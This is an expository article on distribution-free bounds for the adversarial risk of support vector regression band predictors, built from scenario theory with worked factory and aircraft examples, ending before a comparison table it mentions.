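# Bounding a trained predictor's adversarial risk from its own training data

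## Background: risk, overfitting and attacks on a deployed predictor

A predictor is a rule that predicts an output from an input, such as whether it will rain, given the air pressure and cloud cover, or how much lift a wing produces, given its angle to the airflow. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from a training set of past cases whose inputs and outputs are both recorded. The predictor's user wants to know how often it will fail on new cases. If someone may tamper with those cases, the user also wants to know the adversarial risk, which is the probability that some permitted alteration of a new case makes the predictor fail. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find lower and upper bounds on the adversarial risk using only the training set. This result builds on the study of ordinary risk, the probability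 of failure on a new case without an adversary, where the main difficulty already appears.

### Risk and empirical risk

A case is a pair (u, y), where the input u is a list of d numbers and the output y is a single number. The training set holds N cases, which the theory treats as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that one fixed probability distribution produces every case and no case influences another. The user need not know the distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only assumption in this kind of theory that a user cannot verify. The tutorial's weather example meets it imperfectly because rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, though days far apart are close enough to independent.

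The risk of a predictor is the probability that it fails on a new case from the same distribution. The empirical risk is the fraction of cases in a sample on which it fails. Anyone with the sample can calculate the empirical risk, but the risk depends on the unknown distribution and cannot be observed directly. In Langford's illustration, a rule that always forecasts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 recorded days, but its risk might be 0.5.

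Chance alone can produce such a gap. Using the training data adds a worse problem, because the predictor was fitted to the same cases now used to test it. Suppose a factory weighs nine parts and predicts that the next part's weight will fall between the lightest and the heaviest of the nine. The empirical risk on the training set is zero by construction. But if all ten parts are lined up by weight, the new part is equally likely to be in any of the ten places, and it falls outside the predicted interval if it is the lightest or the heaviest. Averaged over training sets, the prediction therefore fails with probability 2/10. This holds for any distribution of weights, as long as no two parts weigh exactly the same.

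More flexible rules can do much worse. Suppose a rule fits a straight line through two data points and predicts that every output lies exactly on the line. It makes no errors on its two training cases and fails on practically every new one. This is called overfitting, where a rule follows accidents of the training set that new cases do not share. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, trace the bias to the optimisation, which pushes the solution against the data until some points sit at its edge. They add that two solutions with the same empirical risk can have quite different true risks. The factory's interval and the line through two points are a crude example, since both have an empirical risk of zero.

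### Attacks at deployment and attacks on the training data

So far the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and nobody interferes with them. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates interference by the stage at which it happens. In a poisoning attack the adversary acts during training, for instance by inserting or modifying training cases. In an evasion attack the model is already finished, and the adversary alters the cases it receives, keeping each one similar to the original while changing the prediction. Altered images have led classifiers to take stop signs for speed limit signs and have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. (Backdoor attacks need both: the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to a case at deployment.)

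Attacks during training and attacks at deployment have very different consequences for estimating risk from data. After a poisoning attack, the training set may no longer be a fair sample of future cases. Evasion happens at deployment and leaves the training set intact, so one can take each clean training case and ask what an adversary could have done to it. Campi and colleagues deal with attacks at deployment.

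Their result does cover one narrow kind of training-time corruption. Suppose a fixed rule has moved every training case by a distance of at most h. The corrupted cases are still an i.i.d. sample, but from a shifted distribution, and each genuine case lies within h of its corrupted version. The adversarial risk for shifts of up to h, computed on the corrupted data, is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary risk for genuine cases. This argument doesn't apply if an attacker chooses which cases to alter after seeing the whole training set, because the altered cases are no longer independent.

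NIST also describes many advances in defending against attacks as empirical. People adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it. That is a good reason to want a proven bound, even one that covers only a limited class of perturbations.

### Band predictors and support vector regression

A band predictor answers each input with an interval instead of a single number. It consists of all the cases (u, y) that satisfy

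|y − w·u − b| ≤ γ.

Here w is a list of d slopes, one for each input variable, and b is an offset. The centre of the band is w·u + b, and γ is the distance from the centre to either edge. The predictor fails on a case when the output lies more than γ from the centre, and its risk is the probability of failure. The factory's interval is the simplest such band. It has no slopes, its centre b is midway between the weights of the lightest and heaviest parts, and γ is half the difference between those weights.

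Support vector regression (SVR) is a way to choose w, b and γ from the training set. Campi and colleagues use a version in which training also sets the width of the band. It solves this program:

minimise γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ Σ ξ_i

subject to |y_i − w·u_i − b| − γ ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0, for i = 1, …, N.

The term γ penalises a wide band, which is seldom wrong but gives little information. The term τ‖w‖² penalises steep slopes, which limits how far the band tilts to fit noise in the data. Each ξ_i is the vertical distance from point i to the band, and is zero if the point lies inside it. The constant ρ is the penalty per unit of that distance. The user sets τ and ρ, both positive, before training.

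At the optimum, at most 1/ρ training points lie outside the band. Widening the band by a tiny amount raises the objective by that amount, but also lowers it by ρ times that amount for every point outside. If more than 1/ρ points were outside, widening the band would therefore lower the objective overall. With ρ = 0.05, the band leaves out at most 20 points, however large the training set, and any ρ above 1 forces it to enclose them all. Lowering ρ generally makes the band narrower but leads to more failures.

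Few real data sets fit a straight band well, so users of SVR often replace u with a longer list of features computed from it. A flat band in the features is then a curved band in the original inputs. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, lets the solver fit the curved band without computing the features.

Running the program gives the width of the band but not its risk. Without knowing the risk, a user has no sound way to choose among the bands that different values of ρ produce, because a narrow band may fail often.

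### The held-out test set

The simplest remedy is to keep some cases away from training and use them only for testing. Suppose the finished predictor has risk ε. Each test case is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability ε, and the probability that n test cases bring no failure at all is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the risk is above 1 − β^(1/n), that probability is below β. So a user who sees no failures may conclude that

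risk ≤ 1 − β^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − β, where β is the small probability of a false conclusion that the user is willing to accept.

For n = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the 500th root of β is about 0.982, so the bound is about 0.018. With 99.99% confidence, then, the predictor fails on fewer than one new case in fifty. Langford approximates the bound by ln(1/β)/n. Because β enters through its logarithm, lowering it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only doubles the bound, to about 0.036. But reducing the bound from 0.018 to 0.0018 takes about 5,000 test cases, all without a failure.

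When failures occur, the bound becomes the largest risk at which observing that many failures or fewer would still have probability at least β. A matching calculation gives a lower bound. For the 38 wrong forecasts in 100, Langford's exact calculation puts the true error rate between 0.30 and 0.47 at 90% confidence, so if the true rate were 0.5, the sample would have had unusually few errors. The tutorial recommends this method over the common practice of reporting the average error plus or minus two standard deviations. With no observed failures, the standard deviation is zero and that interval shrinks to a single point at zero risk, even though 500 cases without a failure cannot prove that the risk is zero.

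The coin-tossing argument is distribution-free, meaning that it works for any distribution that produces the cases, provided the cases are independent. It also works for any definition of failure, so if a user can check whether an adversary could have spoiled a given test case, the same formula bounds the adversarial risk. However, the choice of predictor must be final before anyone looks at the test cases.

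### Certifying without a split

Holding back cases for testing leaves fewer for training, which becomes a problem when data are scarce (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023, *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization*). Someone with 600 cases who holds back 500 has 100 left to train on. Cross-validation, which trains and tests repeatedly on different splits of the same data, is less wasteful, but when Langford surveyed the field in 2005, only weak general guarantees existed for some of its variants.

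Could the training set do both jobs? Putting training cases into the held-out formula will not do, and the factory shows by how much it goes wrong. Let it weigh 500 parts and again predict the range from lightest to heaviest. There are no failures among the 500, so the formula returns 0.018 and allows a false conclusion with probability 10⁻⁴. For this interval the probability that the risk exceeds ε is exactly

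(1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰ + 500 ε (1 − ε)⁴⁹⁹.

The first term is the held-out formula, and the second corrects for fitting the interval to the data. At ε = 0.018 the sum is about 10⁻³, so the false conclusion is ten times as likely as the user believes. A small increase in ε, to about 0.023, brings the sum down to 10⁻⁴. The factory can therefore use the same 500 parts to train and certify the interval, and report a bound of 0.023 instead of the 0.018 that 500 further parts would have supported.

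The factory's case is easy because two parts, the lightest and the heaviest, always determine the interval. With SVR, the number of training points that determine the band varies between data sets, and some points may lie outside it. A bound computed from the training data must account for this number, which is unknown before training, and an adversary makes the points harder to count.

These tools come from the scenario approach, a theory of decisions optimised over sampled cases that dates from the mid-2000s. Its distinctive feature, according to Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, is that it certifies a design without a separate test set. Early results bounded the risk using the number of variables in the decision, and the formula for the factory is the case of two variables, b and γ. In *Risk and complexity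 in scenario optimization*, Garatti and Campi (2019) instead used the solution's complexity, which they define as the number of sampled cases whose removal would change it, and showed that this gives a tight estimate of the risk for any distribution. Campi and Garatti (2021), in *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation*, applied the idea to support vector methods without adversaries, and the 2025 paper added the adversary. More recently, Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, derived exact laws that also cover conformal prediction, a family of methods that use calibration data to set the size of their prediction sets.

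## Adversarial risk and training against perturbations

Adversarial risk is defined only once we specify what the adversary may do. Campi and colleagues therefore assign each case (u, y) an adversarial region A_(u,y), the set of altered cases that the adversary may substitute for it. In the simplest version, the region has the same shape for every case. The user picks a set A of permitted shifts (d_u, d_y) in the input and output, and the region consists of all points (u + d_u, y + d_y) with (d_u, d_y) in A.

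A predictor adversarially mispredicts a case if at least one point of the case's region lies outside the band. The adversarial risk is the probability that this happens for a new case:

Risk_A = P{(u, y) : some (ũ, ỹ) in A_(u,y) has |ỹ − w·ũ − b| > γ}.

Given a clean case, the adversary picks the worst point in that case's region. A region counts as one failure if any part of it lies outside the band, no matter how much. The harmful point counts even if an attacker could not find it, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that finding such a point may be computationally infeasible. A real attacker who stays within A may therefore do less harm than Risk_A suggests, but never more.

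If A contains only the zero shift (A = {0}), each region contains only the case itself, and Risk_A is the ordinary risk. Adding shifts to A never lowers Risk_A. So if A includes the zero shift, which lets the adversary leave a case unchanged, the adversarial risk is at least as large as the ordinary risk.

### Inputs, outputs and both

The right choice of A depends on which perturbations can occur. Suppose the sensor that measures a wing's angle to the airflow may be off by up to 0.2 degrees. The wing's lift still depends on its real angle, so the error changes only the input, and A contains the shifts (d_u, 0) with |d_u| ≤ 0.2. Most research on attacks studies perturbations that change only the input, such as an altered image that keeps its original label.

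The factory uses no inputs to predict the weight of its next part, so only the output can be perturbed. If a finished part may absorb moisture and gain up to 0.1 grams, A contains the output shifts from 0 to 0.1 grams. A part that leaves the machine weighing less than 0.1 grams below the top of the predicted interval is an adversarial failure, because moisture could raise its weight above the interval.

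Inputs and output move together in an aircraft example from Campi and colleagues, who predict lift from two angles, the angle of attack and the sideslip angle ψ. The data come from repeated flights of a scale model. The flights were nominally identical but varied a good deal, and the region is an ellipsoid that typically covers the differences between them. It extends 0.2 in the angle of attack, 0.02 in the lift coefficient and 0.5 + 0.5|ψ| in the sideslip angle. The last figure depends on the point: it is 0.5 at zero sideslip and 2.5 when ψ = 4. (Nobody is attacking this aircraft. The "adversary" is whatever makes one flight differ from another.)

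The theory allows regions whose size and shape vary from case to case, as long as a fixed rule assigns a region to each possible case. Work on classification often allows this too. For example, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) uses a perturbation map that gives every input its own set of allowed perturbations.

### When a ball fits inside a linear band

For a linear band one can check a region by hand. Let e = y − w·u − b be the residual, the signed vertical distance from the centre of the band to the point. Suppose the adversary may move the input and output together by a total Euclidean distance of at most r. The residual then becomes

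e + d_y − w·d_u.

The added part is the inner product of the shift (d_u, d_y) with the vector (−w, 1), which has length √(1 + ‖w‖²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most r√(1 + ‖w‖²), and a shift perpendicular to the band attains that maximum. The ball therefore fits inside the band if and only if

|e| + r√(1 + ‖w‖²) ≤ γ.

With one input, slope w = 1, half-width γ = 1 and radius r = 0.2, an adversary that moves both the input and the output can change the residual by up to 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283, so the residual may be at most about 0.717. If only the input moves, the residual can change by up to r‖w‖ = 0.2, and if only the output moves, by up to r = 0.2, so the limit is 0.8 either way. A case with a residual of 0.75 is therefore safe from either movement alone but not from both together.

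The limits for input and output shifts are equal here only because the slope is 1. With a slope of 3, an input shift of 0.2 can change the residual by 0.6, so the original residual can be at most 0.4, while the limit for output shifts stays at 0.8. Steep bands are more vulnerable to input attacks, so the penalty τ‖w‖² in ordinary SVR, which discourages steep slopes, already gives some protection.

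The harm an attack can do also depends on how its size is measured. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the worst residual under an input attack of size δ is |e| + δ‖w‖_*, where e is the residual without the attack and ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the slopes. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of w if δ limits the Euclidean length of the attack, and the sum of the absolute slopes if the adversary can move every input by up to δ at once. With 100 inputs that each have slope 0.1, the length is 1 and the sum is 10, so the second attack adds ten times as much to the worst residual for the same δ.

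### Perturbations that change the true answer

Suppose that y always equals u, and that the band has w = 1, b = 0 and γ = 0.1. Every residual is zero, so the band never fails and its ordinary risk is 0. An adversary who can move the input by up to 0.2 can raise every residual to 0.2, which is more than γ, so the adversarial risk is 1.

Whether an adversarial risk of 1 makes sense depends on what the adversary did. If u is a sensor reading and the adversary falsified it, the output did not change, and the band will miss it. But if the adversary changed the quantity itself, say by turning the wing, the output changed too, and the band still contains it, so the risk should be 0.

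The user can fix this by describing the attack correctly. If the output changes by the same amount as the input, the permitted shifts are (d, d) with |d| ≤ 0.2. Each one changes the residual by d − wd, which is zero, so the adversarial risk drops to zero. But the user has to know how the true output responds to a change in the input, which is usually what the predictor was supposed to learn.

The same ambiguity has produced rival definitions of adversarial risk for classifiers. Write h(x) for the classifier's answer on input x, c(x) for the true answer, and x′ for the altered input. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by what one compares h(x′) with:

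| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 0.001 |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0.25 |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 1 |

The risks in the table follow from their formulas for a simple problem. The input is a string of random bits, and the true answer is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1. The classifier has learned a rule that is too strict, and answers "yes" only if those two bits and 18 others are all 1. The adversary may flip up to three bits.

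The classifier nearly always answers "no". To change that answer, the adversary must switch on every missing bit among the twenty, typically about ten of them, so three flips almost never suffice and the prediction-change risk is tiny. The corrupted-instance risk is about a quarter, because a quarter of the inputs are truly "yes" and the classifier gets almost all of those wrong with no attack at all. Under the error-region definition the adversary always wins. Two flips are enough to make the true answer "yes", and the classifier goes on answering "no". (If the classifier happens to agree, a third flip switches off one of the 18 irrelevant bits.)

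The error-region definition gives the highest risk of the three here, but it would have given the lowest in the example with y = u. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree whenever small perturbations don't change the true answer. The prediction-change definition agrees with them only if the classifier is also correct on the clean inputs. All three remain in use, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines them side by side.

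When only the input is altered, Campi and colleagues' definition extends the corrupted-instance definition to bands, because it compares the prediction at the altered input with the original output. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) also prefer it in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, objecting that even the true function can have a high risk under the corrupted-instance definition. Their most extreme example is parity, the rule for whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the right answer, so the true rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1.

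A related objection is that this definition can favor predictors that ignore their input. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), when the adversary may move an input anywhere, a constant predictor has the lowest corrupted-instance risk. Linear regression becomes constant well before that. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate from the training data a finite attack size beyond which adversarial training sets every slope to zero. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar problem in image classifiers, where increasing robustness to the usual small perturbations made them worse at detecting changes that alter the correct label.

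*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation only if a reference classifier gives the altered input the same label as before. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead requires the true label to stay the same.

These objections are fair, but the corrupted-instance definition has a decisive advantage for anyone working from a training set, because applying it to a training case requires only the predictor and the recorded answer. The error-region definition requires the true answer at every altered input, which nobody has recorded. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs in which two bits always agree and the true answer equals one of them, but nobody knows which. Every training set looks the same either way. If the adversary flips one of the two bits, the two candidate rules disagree, so any predictor must be wrong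 under one of them. Its error-region risk is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one of the rules, and no amount of such data could support a bound below 1/2.

A user who adopts the definition of Campi and colleagues avoids this obstacle, but must either keep the shifts in A too small to change the true answer or move the output along with the input.

### Checking whether a region fits

The bound on Risk_A depends on a count s, which goes up by one for every training point whose region extends outside the band, so each region has to be checked. Campi and colleagues give a general procedure for ball-shaped regions. If the centre of the ball is outside the band, the region doesn't fit. If the centre is inside, they find the nearest point on each of the band's two edges, upper and lower. The closer of these is the critical point. Its distance from the centre, r*, is the radius of the largest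 ball that fits, which they call the maximal set. A region of radius r fits if and only if r ≤ r*.

For the band with w = 1, b = 0 and γ = 1, take the training point u = 0, y = 0.5. The nearest point on the upper edge is (−0.25, 0.75), at a distance of 0.354, and the lower edge is 1.06 away. So r* is 0.354, and a ball of radius 0.2 around the training point fits inside the band. One such calculation per training point is enough to tell whether a ball of any given radius fits, which helps if the user wants to try attacks of several strengths.

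With a linear band, each search for a nearest point is a convex program, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally nearest. Efficient methods also exist for boxes and ellipsoids. For a box, testing the corners would be enough, because the size of the residual is convex and so reaches its maximum at a corner, but a box in 20 inputs and one output has about two million corners.

Kernels make the check harder because they curve the edges of the band. The search for the nearest point is then generally not convex, so the solver may return a point that is farther away. If it does, the calculated r* is too large, and a region may seem to fit when it doesn't. Exceptions include bands built from Bernstein polynomials, for which sum-of-squares optimisation can be used.

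When nothing better is available, one can lay a grid over the region and test each grid point. Each test takes little computation, and Campi and colleagues describe the approach as often effective. However, ten grid points per axis means 1,000 tests for three variables and 100 billion for eleven. The check can also miss violations. A single grid point outside the band proves that the region extends beyond it, but even if all the grid points are inside, part of the region between them may still be outside. Any certificate that relies on the check can therefore make the predictor look safer than it is.

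People who test neural networks also cannot search the entire ball of small changes around an image, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains, this gives only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where those failed.

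A grid can give a safe answer if the user knows a limit L on how steep the centre of the band can be. If every point of the region is within a distance h of some grid point, the residual at any point exceeds the residual at the nearest grid point by at most h√(1 + L²), by the same argument as for the linear band. The whole region therefore lies inside the band if every grid point lies inside it by at least that margin.

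### Training on perturbed copies

An ordinary SVR band takes no account of the adversary, and a user may want one that does. The obvious approach is to ask the band to contain each training point's whole region, by imposing

|ỹ − w·ũ − b| − γ ≤ ξ_i for every (ũ, ỹ) in the region of point i.

A disk or a ball contains infinitely many points, so this program has infinitely many constraints. Such programs are called semi-infinite and are in general much harder to solve than ordinary SVR. Campi and colleagues replace A in the training program by a finite set Â of M shifts, so that each training point comes with M perturbed copies (ũ_i⁽ʲ⁾, ỹ_i⁽ʲ⁾). The program minimises the same objective as ordinary SVR, but the constraints are now

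|ỹ_i⁽ʲ⁾ − w·ũ_i⁽ʲ⁾ − b| − γ ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0, for j = 1, …, M and i = 1, …, N.

The M copies of a point share a single ξ_i, so the program penalizes only the largest violation among them. With 500 training points and five copies of each, there are 2,500 band constraints, which standard solvers handle easily. The kernel version needs 2,500 coefficients, compared with 500 for ordinary SVR. Setting Â = {0} gives ordinary SVR.

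Is it really so hard to enforce all of A? For a linear band it is not. By the earlier calculation, the infinitely many constraints for a ball of radius r collapse into one:

|y_i − w·u_i − b| + r√(1 + ‖w‖²) − γ ≤ ξ_i.

This constraint is convex, so a solver can handle it directly. Carrizosa, Gordillo and Plastria (2007), in *Support Vector Regression for imprecise data*, derived constraints of this kind for a fixed-width version of SVR, where each input lies in a ball or box and each output in an interval. For boxes, the constraints are linear and don't require listing the box's corners. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, built solvers for large linear problems that train on the exact worst case.

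Curved bands are harder because finding the worst point in a region is itself a non-convex problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still describes the adversarial training of kernel methods as an important open problem, and offers an approximation for classifiers. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary perturb the features computed from the input instead of the input itself, so the worst case can be found exactly. But a ball in feature space may contain points that no permitted change to the input would produce, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* criticises earlier methods of this type as often too conservative.

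Other kinds of training program can be hard even without kernels. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, found that enforcing a whole uncertainty set in these problems usually leads to an NP-hard program, for which no efficient general method is known. This happens even when the set is a box. A finite Â avoids all of these difficulties, and the same approach works for any convex training program of this type.

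However, the finite program can miss attacks. In their simulated example, Campi and colleagues use five copies for a disk-shaped region, placed at its centre and its top, bottom, left and right points. For the band with slope 1 and disks of radius 0.2, none of these five shifts changes the residual by more than 0.2, but some point on the disk changes it by 0.283. A training point with a residual of 0.75 therefore satisfies all five constraints when γ = 1, but part of its disk lies outside the band. Adding the four diagonal points includes the worst shift for this slope. For other slopes, at least one of the eight outer points produces at least 92% of the worst change.

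A gap like this does not invalidate the guarantee, which does not depend on Â covering A. Â is used to train the predictor, and A is used only to evaluate it. Once training has fixed w, b and γ, the user checks the full region around each training point, including the parts that no perturbed copy represented. If Â was a poor choice, more regions stick out and the upper bound on the risk rises, but the bound remains valid.

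Because of this separation, a user can train an ordinary band with Â = {0} and evaluate it under attack, or train against weak perturbations and evaluate against strong ones. Trying another A requires repeating the containment checks but not the training.

Success in adversarial training does not show that a model is robust. In their 2023 work on linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models still make large errors on new perturbed cases, often much larger than their adversarial error in training. This is overfitting to perturbed data, so counting the training regions that stick out cannot be enough to bound the adversarial risk.

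## The count taken from the training data and the interval it gives

To bound the adversarial risk, Campi and colleagues count the training regions that stick out of the band together with the training points that hold the band in place. They call the total the adversarial complexity, s. A training point adds one to s if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some point of its adversarial region lies outside the band;
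- at least one of its perturbed copies lies exactly on the border of the band;
- at least one of its perturbed copies lies outside the band.

A point that meets several conditions adds only one to the count. When every shift in Â also belongs to A, each copy lies in the region. If a copy is outside the band, part of the region is too, so the last condition does not change the count.

A training point counts as mispredicted if any of its perturbed copies falls outside the band, and the share of the N points mispredicted this way is the empirical adversarial risk. Overfitting can make this share misleadingly low. The more points lie on the border of the band, the more closely training has fitted the band to the sample, because deleting a border point can move the band, while deleting a point whose copies all lie well inside leaves it unchanged.

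Suppose two bands each enclose all 500 training regions, so both have zero empirical adversarial risk. The first touches copies of 3 training points, and the second touches copies of 24. At β = 10⁻⁴, the upper bound on the adversarial risk is 0.039 for the first band and 0.11 for the second.

### Nine parts, counted by hand

Nine parts from the factory weigh 49.1, 49.5, 49.7, 49.9, 50.0, 50.1, 50.5, 50.6 and 50.7 grams. There are no inputs and so no slopes, and training only has to choose the two ends of an interval. With ρ = 0.4, lowering the upper end by one gram reduces γ by 0.5 but adds 0.4 to the penalty for each part above that end. This lowers the sum of γ and the penalty when one part is above the end, but raises it when two are, because the penalty then grows by 0.8. The upper end therefore stops at the second-heaviest part, and for the same reason the lower end stops at the second-lightest.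 Ordinary training (Â = {0}) gives the interval from 49.5 to 50.6.

Without an adversary, s is 4, because the parts weighing 49.1 and 50.7 grams lie outside the interval and those weighing 49.5 and 50.6 grams lie on its border.

If an adversary can shift any weight by up to 0.15 grams in either direction, the regions of those four parts all extend outside the interval. So does the region of the 50.5-gram part, which could become 50.65 grams, so s = 5. The two parts on the border meet the first condition as well as the second, because the slightest outward shift takes them outside.

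The same thing happens with any number of inputs. If training used only the clean cases and A is a full ball, a training point on the border always has part of its ball outside the band, so the count is the number of regions that do not fit. This shortcut fails for a one-sided attack. If moisture can only add weight, up to 0.1 grams, the region of the 49.5-gram part runs from 49.5 to 49.6 grams and fits inside the interval, but the part still counts because it touches the border.

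A robust interval can be trained on three copies of each part: one 0.15 grams lighter, one unchanged and one 0.15 grams heavier. Both ends move outward by 0.15, so the interval runs from 49.35 to 50.75. Only the regions of the lightest and heaviest parts extend outside it. The regions of the 49.5-gram and 50.6-gram parts just fit, but each has a copy on the border, so both parts count toward s. The 50.5-gram part no longer counts, so s is back to 4.

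The last condition matters when the user evaluates this wider interval without an adversary. Only the 49.1-gram part now lies outside the interval. Two parts count because their copies touch the border. The 50.7-gram part lies inside, but it also counts because its heavier copy, at 50.85 grams, lies outside.

| Training | Evaluated against | Region leaves | Copy touches, region fits | Copy leaves, region fits | s | Bounds on the risk (β = 0.1) |
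|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | no attack | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.087 to 0.840 |
| Clean weights | shifts up to 0.15 g | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.159 to 0.906 |
| Three copies | shifts up to 0.15 g | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.087 to 0.840 |
| Three copies | no attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | at most 0.840 |

*Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source program for such calculations, gives the interval for a count of 4 out of 9 in a worked example. The same equation gives the interval for a count of 5. Nine parts are far too few for a useful certificate, even at only 90% confidence, but few enough to check by hand.

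Only the first condition depends on the strength of the attack. For the interval trained on clean weights, the four parts on or outside the border always count, even at zero strength, where the two on the border count because they touch it. Each of the other five counts once the permitted shift exceeds its distance to the nearest end. That distance is 0.1 grams for the 50.5-gram part, 0.2 for the 49.7-gram part, 0.4 for the 49.9-gram part and 0.5 for the remaining two. The count therefore rises from 4 to 5, 6, 7 and then 9 as the attack gets stronger. Campi and colleagues suggest plotting the bounds against attack strength to find the strongest attack that keeps the risk below a chosen limit, or to spot a strength at which the risk jumps.

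### From the count to the bounds

Two functions turn the count into bounds. Write ε_L(k) for the lower bound and ε_U(k) for the upper bound when the count is k. Both also depend on N and on β, the largest allowed probability of drawing a training set for which the bounds are false. For k below N, they come from an equation in one unknown, t:

C(N,k) t^(N−k) = (β/2N) Σ C(i,k) t^(i−k) + (β/6N) Σ C(i,k) t^(i−k),

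where i runs from k to N − 1 in the first sum and from N + 1 to 4N in the second.

Here t is a candidate value for one minus the risk, which is the probability that a new case causes no trouble. C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of N. The left side is C(N,k) times the probability that the N − k uncounted points all cause no trouble. The right side adds up the same expression for other sample sizes, smaller than N in the first sum and larger in the second, with small weights proportional to β.

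The equation has exactly two solutions that are not negative. Call them t₁ and t₂, with t₁ the smaller. Then

ε_U(k) = 1 − t₁ and ε_L(k) = max{0, 1 − t₂}.

The maximum keeps the lower bound from going negative when t₂ exceeds 1. If all N points count, the upper bound is 1, and the lower bound comes from a similar equation without the first sum.

The equation has two solutions for t, one on each side of 1 − k/N. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) shows this by dividing the equation by its left side, so that each term on the right becomes a weighted ratio comparing sample size i with sample size N. At t = 1 − k/N, which corresponds to a risk of exactly k/N, none of these ratios exceeds 1. The first sum has at most N terms with weight β/2N, and the second has 3N terms with weight β/6N, so each sum contributes at most β/2 and the total is at most β, which is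 less than 1. The terms for small samples grow without limit as t falls towards zero, and the terms for large samples grow without limit as t increases. The total is convex in t, so it passes through 1 once on each side of 1 − k/N, and k/N always lies between the two bounds.

For the factory's four parts out of nine, with β = 0.1, the equation is

126 t⁵ = 0.00556 (1 + 5t + 15t² + 35t³ + 70t⁴) + 0.00185 (210t⁶ + … + 58,905t³²).

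The equation's solutions are t₁ = 0.160 and t₂ = 0.913, which give an upper bound of 0.840 and a lower bound of 0.087, on either side of 4/9. The small samples supply more than 99% of the right side at t₁, and the large samples supply more than 99% at t₂, so the first sum effectively sets the upper bound and the second sets the lower bound.

The binomial coefficients become enormous for realistic sample sizes. Campi and Garatti therefore rewrite the equation in terms of the risk ε = 1 − t and probabilities that standard software can calculate. Let Bin(n, ε) be the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability ε. For ε between 0 and 1, the equation is equivalent to

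(β/3) P{Bin(N, ε) > k} + (β/6) P{Bin(4N+1, ε) > k} = (1 + β/6N) · Nε · P{Bin(N, ε) = k}.

A computer can solve this by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the solution until it is short enough. The search for the upper bound starts with the interval from k/N to 1, and the search for the lower bound starts with the interval from 0 to k/N.

When the sample is large and ε is near the upper bound, more than k failures are almost certain, so the left side is close to β/2. A calculator is then enough to find the upper bound. In the factory example, the interval runs from the lightest of the 500 parts to the heaviest. Two parts lie on its border and none lies outside, so k = 2. Let β = 10⁻⁴. At ε = 0.035, the probability of exactly two failures in 500 trials is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by Nε = 17.5 gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to β/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the upper bound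 is about 0.035.

The general formula's 0.035 is higher than the 0.023 from the exact formula for this interval, because the general formula must hold for whatever count the data produce. The general formula also reserves half of β for the lower bound, but this makes little difference here. Campi and Garatti's one-sided version uses all of β for the upper bound and only reduces 0.035 to 0.0335.

### How fast the interval narrows

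The equation does not show at a glance how the bounds depend on s, N and β. Campi and Garatti derive explicit inequalities that do:

ε_U(s) ≤ s/N + (2√(s+1)/N)(√ln(s+1) + 4) + 2√(s+1) √ln(1/β)/N + ln(1/β)/N,

ε_L(s) ≥ s/N − (3√(s+1)/N)(√ln(s+1) + 2) − 3√(s+1) √ln(1/β)/N.

Both bounds start from s/N, the share of training points counted. The terms containing √(s+1)/N allow for sampling error, since a count of about s typically varies by about √s from one sample to another. The factor √ln(s+1) grows slowly and is only about 2 when s is 67. The terms with ln(1/β) widen the interval as the required confidence rises. The last term of the upper bound, ln(1/β)/N, does not depend on s and equals Langford's approximation for a held-out test set of N cases with no failures.

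These inequalities show how the bounds behave, but Campi and Garatti warn against using them for practical calculations because they are much looser than the equation. The table compares the two for N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, using intervals that Campi and colleagues computed from the equation.

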